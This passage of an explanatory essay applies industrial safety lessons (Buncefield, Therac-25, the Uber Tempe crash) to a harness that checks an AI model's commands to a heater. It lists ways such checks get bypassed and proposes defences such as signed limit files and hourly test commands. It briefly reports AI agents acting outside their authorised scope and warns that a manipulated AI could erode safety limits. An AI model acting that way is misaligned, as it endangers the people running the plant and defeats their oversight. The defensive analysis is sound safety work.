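or one in 100 years. If nobody knows about the bypass, nobody stands by, and the rate is one in ten years.

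People may also take risks that they would avoid if they knew the check was bypassed. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument that redundant safety devices encourage risk taking. On the vessel, a manager might let the model use full power instead of 60 percent, trusting the trip to prevent an accident. If that raises the number of unsafe commands from one a year to five, the safety case still shows one accident in 200 years, but with a silent bypass the real rate is one in two years.

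Staff also can't tell from a year without accidents whether the trip is working. The command check misses about one in ten unsafe commands. At one unsafe command a year, a vessel with no working trip has about a 90 percent chance of getting through the year without overheating from a command.

Indicator lights can lead an operator to skip a backup. In her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), MIT safety researcher Nancy Leveson describes an Air Force system with two relief valves. The operator was supposed to open the second valve if the first failed. He sent the command to open the first, and the lights showed it as open when it was still closed. They were wired to show that the valve had power, not that it had moved. The operator therefore didn't open the second valve, and there was an explosion. The risk assessment had correctly found that the two valves were unlikely to fail together,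 but it didn't include the wiring.

The vessel could have the same flaw. If a "trip ready" light shows only that the trip has power, the light stays on even when somebody has bypassed the contactor with a wire, and the heater will keep running after the contactor opens. A better indicator would measure the current in the heater cable whenever the trip opens the contactor, and raise an alarm if any remains. The contactor opens only during a test or a real demand, so somebody still has to check for bypass wires in between.

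The formula for partial bypass is useful here too. Bloomfield and Rushby note that confidence in a safety case can be expressed as a probability, so that 95 percent confidence means expecting to be wrong one time in twenty. The letter b can then stand for the chance that the trip is bypassed right now without anyone knowing. An owner who is only 95 percent sure that the trip is connected can't claim a failure probability better than

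0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 ≈ 0.06,

however good the trip is. If a technician spends ten minutes opening the panel and confirming that the contactor really cuts the power, b drops to almost zero for that day. That is probably the cheapest risk reduction available for this vessel.

### Accidents in which nothing fails

All these calculations treat an accident as a chain of failures, in which a bad command gets past a failed check and then a failed trip. Leveson argues in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) that this misses a growing share of accidents. Parts that all work as designed can still cause harm together, particularly when software does what its developers intended in a situation where that is dangerous. She treats safety as a problem of controlling the whole system, including its operators and managers.

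Leveson's main example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators were warming a reactor with ethylbenzene after a maintenance stop when the ethylbenzene unexpectedly reacted with the catalyst and produced gas. A protection system then closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, as it was designed to do, and this trapped the gas. The pressure rose too fast for the relief devices, and the reactor exploded. Leveson points out that no physical safety control had failed before the reactor gave way, so more reliable devices would have made no difference.

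Something similar could happen to the vessel. Suppose the trip's sensor is close to the cooling coil and the trip resets itself when the reading falls. The trip cuts the heater, the coil cools the oil around the sensor, and the trip turns the heater back on while the oil near the heater is still close to 200 °C. The sensor reads correctly, the trip follows its settings, and the model's heating command is within the permitted limit. The figure of one accident in 1,000 years doesn't include this accident, because none of the probabilities multiplied to get that figure covers it.

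Leveson also objects to the multiplication itself, writing in *Engineering a Safer World* that analysts who multiply small probabilities, assuming independence, get impossibly small numbers. At Bhopal, the same management decisions lay behind several safeguards being out of operation at once, which would otherwise look like an extraordinary coincidence. *Barrier Diagram (bow tie) Quality Issues for Operating Managers*, a 2013 paper for chemical engineers, likewise warns that management can make barriers dependent that analysts normally treat as independent. This is also common-cause failure, but the shared cause is a management decision rather than a thermometer. A manager who postpones the trip's yearly test to save money may well postpone the review of the command check too.

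There is some evidence that Leveson's alternative, STPA, finds hazards that older methods miss. An analyst using STPA starts from the losses to be prevented and asks which control actions could lead to them, and when. For the vessel, the analyst would ask when "turn the heater back on" is unsafe, which leads fairly directly to the misplaced sensor. Leveson describes a comparison at a fertiliser plant, where an experienced team had used the standard method, HAZOP. In HAZOP, specialists work through possible deviations such as "no flow". The team produced 436 actions but missed a design flaw that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. An STPA team less than half the size, which knew nothing of the fire, found the flaw in less than half the time. This is a single comparison, reported by STPA's developer, who says that scientific comparisons in the process industry are only beginning.

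The arithmetic is still useful. Leveson writes that her approach extends the old assumptions instead of discarding them, and that designers still have to control component failures. The figures are weak as predictions, but they can still be good enough for comparing two designs. If the true number of unsafe commands is ten a year instead of one, both estimated accident rates for the vessel are too low by a factor of ten, but unsafe commands still cause 100 times as many accidents without a trip as with one.

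Interaction accidents can be added to the comparison as an unknown. Suppose they happen once in 100 years whether or not the vessel has a trip. The totals are then

0.001 + 0.01 = 0.011 accidents a year with the trip,

0.1 + 0.01 = 0.11 accidents a year without it.

The claim of one accident in 1,000 years was wrong by a factor of eleven, so Leveson is right that nobody should have relied on it. The trip still prevents nine accidents in ten. Removing it would make the vessel safer only if it caused more than about one extra accident every ten years, which would be surprising for a device with one sensor and one contactor. A protection system can contribute to an accident, as one did at Moerdijk, so the designers should still look for such cases.

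The comparison can also include designs that don't need a trip. Dulac and colleagues call redundancy and protection systems "among the least effective and the most costly approaches" to safety, and would rather remove the hazard. (Their list of better methods includes interlocks, so it isn't clear which group the vessel's trip belongs to.) Koelemij similarly complains that AI safety has many protection layers but very few equivalents of inherently safer design. The vessel's owner could fit a heater so weak that the oil levels off at 190 °C at full power, where the vessel loses heat as fast as the heater supplies it. Batches would take longer to warm up, and a strong enough reaction in the oil could still be dangerous. But neither a command from the model nor a stuck switch could overheat the oil by itself, and bypassing the trip would make no difference to either hazard unless somebody fitted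 a bigger heater.

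## How do final checks come to be bypassed?

Few owners can redesign their equipment to need no trip, so most have to keep one working for decades. In three well-documented accidents, the final check was missing or disabled when it was needed, each time for ordinary reasons. Contractors at a fuel depot left a switch disabled after testing it. The maker of a radiation machine dropped hardware interlocks because it trusted its software. A company developing self-driving cars turned off a car's own emergency braking because it interfered with the self-driving computer.

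### Buncefield: a switch left off after its test

Tank 912 at the Buncefield depot had a gauge that showed the petrol level on a screen and set off three alarms as the tank filled. An independent high-level switch, set above those alarm levels, was supposed to close the incoming pipelines automatically, much as the vessel's trip cuts the heater. The official account of the causes is the Competent Authority's *Buncefield* (2011), written jointly by HSE and the Environment Agency.

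Petrol began flowing into the tank at 18:50 on Saturday 10 December 2005. At 03:05 the next morning the gauge stuck, and the reading stayed below all three alarm levels while the tank kept filling. The high-level switch didn't trigger either. At 05:37 petrol started to spill from vents in the roof, and the vapour spread into a cloud about 360 metres across. Just after 06:00 somebody pressed the fire alarm button, which started a water pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud. More than 250,000 litres had escaped by then. The explosion injured over 40 people, and the fire burned for five days.

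A working switch should have closed the valves before the tank overflowed, whatever the gauge showed. This one had a test lever that was horizontal in normal operation. Raising the lever imitated a full tank and set off the alarm. The lever could also move down, because customers could install the same switch to detect a low level, but on a high-level switch the lower position disabled the switch. A padlock was meant to hold the lever horizontal between tests. The contractor's staff apparently thought the padlock was for preventing tampering and didn't fit it, so after a test the lever either stayed in the disabled position or could drop into it.

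A technician could therefore test the switch, see it pass and leave it unable to work. More frequent testing doesn't help against this. Suppose one test in 20 leaves the vessel's trip disabled until the next test. With yearly tests, the trip's probability of failure is about

0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06.

Testing ten times a year would reduce the 0.01, which comes from welded contacts, to 0.001. The 0.05 would stay the same, because every test is another chance to leave the trip off. The switch's manufacturer later fixed the problem by adding a pin that stops the lever from going below horizontal.

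There had been plenty of warnings. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. In April 2004 people at the site knew that the previous switch on the same tank wasn't working, but the tank stayed in use without a working switch until a new one arrived in July. Another busy tank ran without a switch for at least nine months. The Competent Authority points out that the unreliable gauge and the disabled switch each made the site depend more on the other, and that management never examined the two together. Auditors had checked that a safety system was in place, but not whether anyone used it or it was effective.

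The Major Incident Investigation Board's *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* sensibly calls for high-integrity systems to keep fuel inside the tank. However, a more reliable switch with the same lever would still not have worked with the lever down.

### Therac-25: interlocks left out of the design

The Therac-25 treated cancer patients with beams of electrons or X-rays. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, and some of them died. Leveson writes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents. The standard account, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), is based on lawsuits and government files.

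The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had helped to develop the Therac-6 and the Therac-20. Both were existing machines with a computer added for convenience, and they kept their hardware interlocks. AECL designed the Therac-25 for computer control from the start. Since the software could monitor the machine, the company decided not to duplicate all the hardware protection. One programmer wrote the software over several years, reusing some routines from the Therac-6.

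AECL's safety analysis of March 1983 left out programming errors, on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It covered only faults in the computer's hardware and random errors, even though the software was now the final check for some hazards. AECL gave the event "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹ without justifying the figure.

After the first overdose, in Marietta, Georgia, AECL's engineers told the hospital's physicist that the fault he suspected wasn't possible. After the second, in Hamilton, Ontario, they blamed a small switch, although they couldn't reproduce its failure, and claimed their fix had made the machine 100,000 times safer. A hospital in Tyler, Texas, put its machine back into service on 7 April 1986 because nobody could find an electrical fault. Four days later the machine overdosed another patient. Its instruments gave no warning because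 the chambers that measured the dose saturated in the intense beam and gave a low reading.

The hardware interlocks missing from the Therac-25 would probably have prevented the Tyler deaths. Leveson and Turner report that the older Therac-20 contained the same software error implicated in those deaths, but its interlocks prevented injuries. The two machines differed in other ways, but neither of the other accidents offers such a direct comparison between a system with the check and one without it.

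In February 1987 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) concluded that software alone could not ensure safe operation. It required a hardware interlock on the turntable that positions equipment in the beam. AECL also added a circuit that detects unsafe radiation levels and stops the beam after a single pulse. A consultant and a Canadian regulator had already asked for extra hardware protection in the autumn of 1985, before the last four overdoses. After each accident, AECL had looked for the particular fault that caused it. A separate circuit would also have protected patients against faults that nobody had found.

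Leveson and Turner conclude that designers should not remove standard hardware interlocks when they add computer control. Leveson writes in a later article, *The Therac-25*, that software often controls the hardware backups that remain. An owner may therefore see a contactor on the vessel's wiring diagram and assume there is an independent trip, even though the harness controls when the contactor opens.

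### Tempe: emergency braking disabled under computer control

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving system killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

| Time before impact | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44 mph | The radar detects the woman, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
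| 5.2 to 1.5 s | 44 to 45 mph | The classification keeps changing, and each change discards her earlier positions, so the system can't predict her path |
| 1.2 s | 43 mph | The system recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 s | 41 mph | The system plans only a gradual slowdown and sounds an alert |
| 0.02 s | 39 mph | The human operator turns the wheel |

The Volvo's factory-installed automatic emergency braking could detect pedestrians, but Uber's design disabled it whenever the self-driving system was in control. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible because the radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no rule for which system's commands took priority.

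The disabled factory system would probably have saved the woman's life. In Volvo's simulations, it began braking 1.4 seconds before impact. It avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of her movement, and in the other three the car hit her at less than 10 mph. These results may be optimistic, because Volvo assumed ideal sensors and the car was travelling at about 44 mph, slightly above the pedestrian function's design limit of 43 mph. But when the British centre Thatcham Research tested a real Volvo with a moving dummy, the car also either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot before hitting it.

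Uber's own braking was weaker than Volvo's. Uber added the one-second suppression because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, and the car covered about 19 metres in that second. If a crash was unavoidable when the suppression ended, the system was not designed to brake hard just to reduce the impact. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, applying the system's maximum braking at once, 1.2 seconds before impact, would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 17 mph. But Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, and within that limit the car would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph. Removing the suppression alone would therefore have achieved much less than leaving Volvo's system on.

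The only remaining check was the human operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. Uber had removed the second operator from its cars about five months earlier. It had cameras pointed at the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. The NTSB also concluded that disabling Volvo's systems without fully replacing them had removed a layer of safety.

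By the time Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had moved its radars to a different frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. The radars and the braking system did conflict, but Uber fixed the problem within nine months.

### The same routes in an AI harness

A harness can lose its final check in the same ways. The last three rows of the table describe weaknesses at Buncefield and in the Therac-25 that didn't necessarily cause the accidents.

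| Route | In the accidents | Likely form in a harness |
|---|---|---|
| Left off after testing | The lever on the Buncefield switch | A test mode that records violations without blocking them stays on after an update |
| Designed out | The Therac-25's missing interlocks | A new heater has no limiter of its own because the harness already has a temperature rule |
| Disabled because it interfered or tripped falsely | Volvo's emergency braking | Developers turn a rule that blocks commands into one that only warns |
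| A second path to the equipment | Pipelines that the Buncefield control room didn't control | A maintenance script writes to the controller directly |
| Limits edited to let work continue | Alarm settings that all control room staff could change | Somebody raises a limit for one batch and never restores it |
| Approval without reading | Therac-25 operators could confirm entries by pressing return | An operator approves a long script with one click |

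The maintenance script is easy to overlook because it may be older than the harness. Technicians might have written it to warm the vessel for cleaning, long before a model controlled the heater. It becomes dangerous when it runs during a batch, because its commands don't go through the command check. Buncefield's supervisors had a similar problem because other sites controlled two of their three pipelines. Shortly before the explosion, the flow in one of those two rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without the supervisors' knowledge. Their screen had a red emergency stop button, but nobody had ever connected it to the valves.

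Edited limits are harder to recognise as a bypass because the check is still running. Suppose an operator raises the command check's limit from 180 °C to 182 °C to finish a slow batch, and a colleague later raises it to 184 °C. Each change is small, but the check now acts only 1 °C below the trip. The Competent Authority found no sign that the open alarm settings at Buncefield contributed to the accident, but supervisors there did sometimes let tanks fill past the highest gauge alarm when space was short, and they had no written procedure on whether this was allowed. People under pressure to finish a batch can erode a plant's margins through changes that each look plausible. Koelemij (2026), in *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process*, warns that a manipulated AI could do the same.

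Checks also disappear because nobody remembers what they were for. The contractor at Buncefield would probably have fitted the padlock if somebody had explained what it was for. Leveson and Turner recommend recording the reasons for design decisions so that later changes don't undo them by accident. In a harness, a comment next to each rule could name the hazard and give the calculation behind the limit. Without the comment, a rule that caps the heater at 50 percent when the oil level is low may look like a leftover to a new developer, or to a coding model told to simplify the program. Each comment takes a few minutes to write, but somebody has to keep it correct as the program changes.

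The model can also cause a bypass, since OpenAI and Anthropic both reported in 2026 that agents had acted outside their authorised scope. The check may therefore be bypassed at the same time as the model issues a command that needed checking.

### Why false trips are such a strong motive

A reasonable operator might want the trip off. With a cautious setpoint or an unsteady model, the earlier figure of one false trip every three weeks means about 17 interrupted batches a year. The trip is needed only about 0.15 times a year, when an unsafe command is missed or the switch sticks, so there are roughly 115 false trips for every real one. An operator who switches the trip off will therefore see the work go better, probably for years.

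CISA and ASD's ACSC list false alarms among the risks of AI in industrial plants, because false alarms cause downtime and distract operators, which can lead to further mistakes. So an AI monitor can add false alarms to the trips that unsteady control causes.

Operators need a better option than tolerating false trips or disabling them. They could report each one as a fault to someone with the time and authority to find and fix the cause. A noisy thermometer needs replacing, and a model that lets the temperature swing needs a different controller underneath it. Raising the setpoint is acceptable only if the margin calculation allows it. This work takes engineering time and may require stopping production.

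Waiting briefly to confirm a reading is a legitimate way to reduce false trips. The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing braking could be technically reasonable in a system still under development, but criticised combining it with the decision not to brake when braking would only soften a crash. The vessel's trip also waits, but its setpoint allows for the delay. If an operator lengthens the delay from 20 to 40 seconds to stop false trips, the oil can heat up by another 6 °C, so the margin has to grow by the same amount. Uber's car had no such allowance, because the one-second delay started only when a collision was imminent.

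### When approval becomes routine

Human approval can stop working as a safeguard without any change to the software. Suppose the model sends 1,000 commands a day and a person has to approve each one. At ten seconds per command, that takes about 2 hours and 47 minutes of uninterrupted reading a day. If one command in 10,000 is unsafe, the reader sees one about every ten days, and few people would still be reading carefully by then.

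The makers of the Therac-25 faced the same conflict between care and convenience. They changed the machine so that operators could confirm that an entry was correct by pressing return. Leveson and Turner consider this one of several changes that made the machine easier to use but less safe. The key press still counted as a confirmation, but operators no longer had to compare anything.

Better automation can make human monitoring less reliable. The NTSB cites research showing that people are less likely to notice a failure in a system that seldom fails. The operator in Tempe had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's test cars had driven it about 50,000 times.

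A harness can reduce the number of requests by sending a person only those that the fixed rules can't resolve. Each request should show the current state and the effect of the command, such as "oil at 176 °C, heater from 20 to 80 percent", instead of a page of code. For unusual changes, the harness could ask the person to type the new value. This is slower, but it's hard to type a value without looking at it.

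A harness could also measure attention. After the crash, Uber installed cameras that alerted both the operator and a supervisor when the operator looked away for several seconds. A harness could record how long each request stays open, since someone who approves a 60-line script in two seconds has not read it. This check is easy to add, but people can learn to defeat it by waiting before they click. Approval settings that users can change during a session, as in Osprey, need the same supervision.

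### How plants manage a necessary bypass

Some bypasses are unavoidable. A technician may have to replace the trip's sensor while the plant is running, for example. Plants that follow IEC 61511 treat this as a temporary change with its own controls. For the vessel, the procedure could be:

1. Authorisation: someone who isn't responsible for finishing the batch signs a form that names the trip, the reason and the hazard.
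2. Substitute protection: the technician disconnects the model, and a second person watches an independent thermometer with a hand near the main switch.
3. Time limit: the permit lasts four hours, and continuing after that requires a new signature.
4. Alarm: a light stays on in the control room for as long as the bypass is active.
5. Proof test: the technician heats the new sensor, confirms that the contactor cuts the power, and has a second person check that everything is back in its normal position.

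The last check matters because of what happened at Buncefield, where the test itself could leave the switch disabled.

The time limit probably prevents the most exposure. Suppose technicians bypass the vessel's trip three times a year for four hours each, or 12 hours in all. If they forget to restore it once in 100 times, and only the yearly test reveals the mistake, a forgotten bypass lasts about six months on average. This adds

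3 × 0.01 × 4,380 ≈ 131 hours

of bypass a year, about eleven times the planned amount. A timer on the bypass switch that turns the heater off after four hours would remove nearly all of it. Doing the repairs twice as fast would save only six hours.

All of these steps take time or disrupt production. The form may take half an hour, and the substitute protection occupies a second person for the afternoon. A repair that overruns its permit can ruin the batch, and the proof test adds another interruption. If the procedure makes a ten-minute job take all day, technicians will be tempted to bypass the check with a piece of wire. A quick procedure for simple jobs may therefore be safer than a stricter one that people avoid.

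The procedure also covers only declared bypasses. Nobody at Buncefield would have asked for a permit to disable the high-level switch, because nobody there knew it was disabled. Undeclared bypasses must be detected another way.

### What carries over to software

Authorisation, alarms and time limits carry over to a command check fairly easily. A developer who needs to suspend a rule can request an override that names the rule, shows a warning on the operator's screen and expires after an hour. Substitute protection is harder to provide, because a person can watch a thermometer for an afternoon but can't judge a fast stream of commands. The simplest substitute is again to disconnect the model.

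Digitally signing the file that holds the limits protects against unnoticed edits. A digital signature is a code calculated from a file with a secret key, and any later change to the file makes the signature invalid. The command check verifies the signature whenever it loads its limits and doesn't run if the signature is invalid. This works only if the model can't access the key. Every legitimate change also needs a person who holds the key, so a wrong limit discovered overnight may stop production until that person is available. A second key holder shortens the wait but adds another key to protect. The signature shows only that nobody has changed the file since a key holder signed it, not that the limits are right.

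A periodic test command can reveal that a check no longer works. For the vessel, the harness could have a spare output wired to a lamp that no command is allowed to switch on. Once an hour, a timer sends a command to switch on the lamp, using the same path as the model's commands, and the check must refuse it. If the lamp lights or no refusal comes back, the heater shuts off and an alarm sounds. The test uses a harmless lamp because requesting full power near 180 °C would be dangerous if the check had failed.

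Suppose an update silently disables the check once in ten years. With a yearly test, the fault lasts six months on average, so the check is not working 5 percent of the time. With an hourly test, the fault lasts half an hour on average, and the figure falls to about 0.0006 percent. The test is easy to run, but a faulty timer or a lost reply can stop the heater needlessly. The lamp also tests only one rule, so developers still need to try the others on a simulator after every update. The check must not treat the test command as a special case, or it could keep rejecting that command while accepting all others.

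Hourly tests are better suited to software than to the trip. Testing the trip that often would open the vessel's contactor 8,760 times a year, interrupting the heating each time and wearing out the contacts. A fault in the contactor or its sensor still needs a technician.

The lamp test wouldn't reveal the maintenance script, because the script's commands don't pass through the check. The harness can find a second path like this by comparing its own records with those of the heater's controller. If the controller received 1,441 settings in a day and the check approved 1,440, one came from somewhere else. This works only if the controller keeps its own log and somebody investigates the differences. Most will have an innocent explanation, such as an operator using the local panel. Because the comparison happens after the commands are sent, it can lead to the script's removal but can't stop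 its first command. To prevent that, the controller would have to accept commands only from the check, and the technicians' other tools would then stop working.

Finally, the controller can use the watchdog described earlier to default to the safe state when the check sends no signal. The watchdog doesn't detect a check that is running in test mode and approving everything, so the harness also needs the hourly test.

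With this default, any crash, update or network fault can stop the heater. If a weekly harness restart stops it each time, that makes 52 stops a year, three times as many as the false trips that already gave operators a reason to switch the trip off. At 175 °C an approval can safely last up to 17 seconds, so a 10-second restart might not stop the heater if a fresh approval came just before it. Developers can do longer updates between batches, and would be wise to arrange this before they install the default, because operators who lose heat every week will eventually ask for a way around it.
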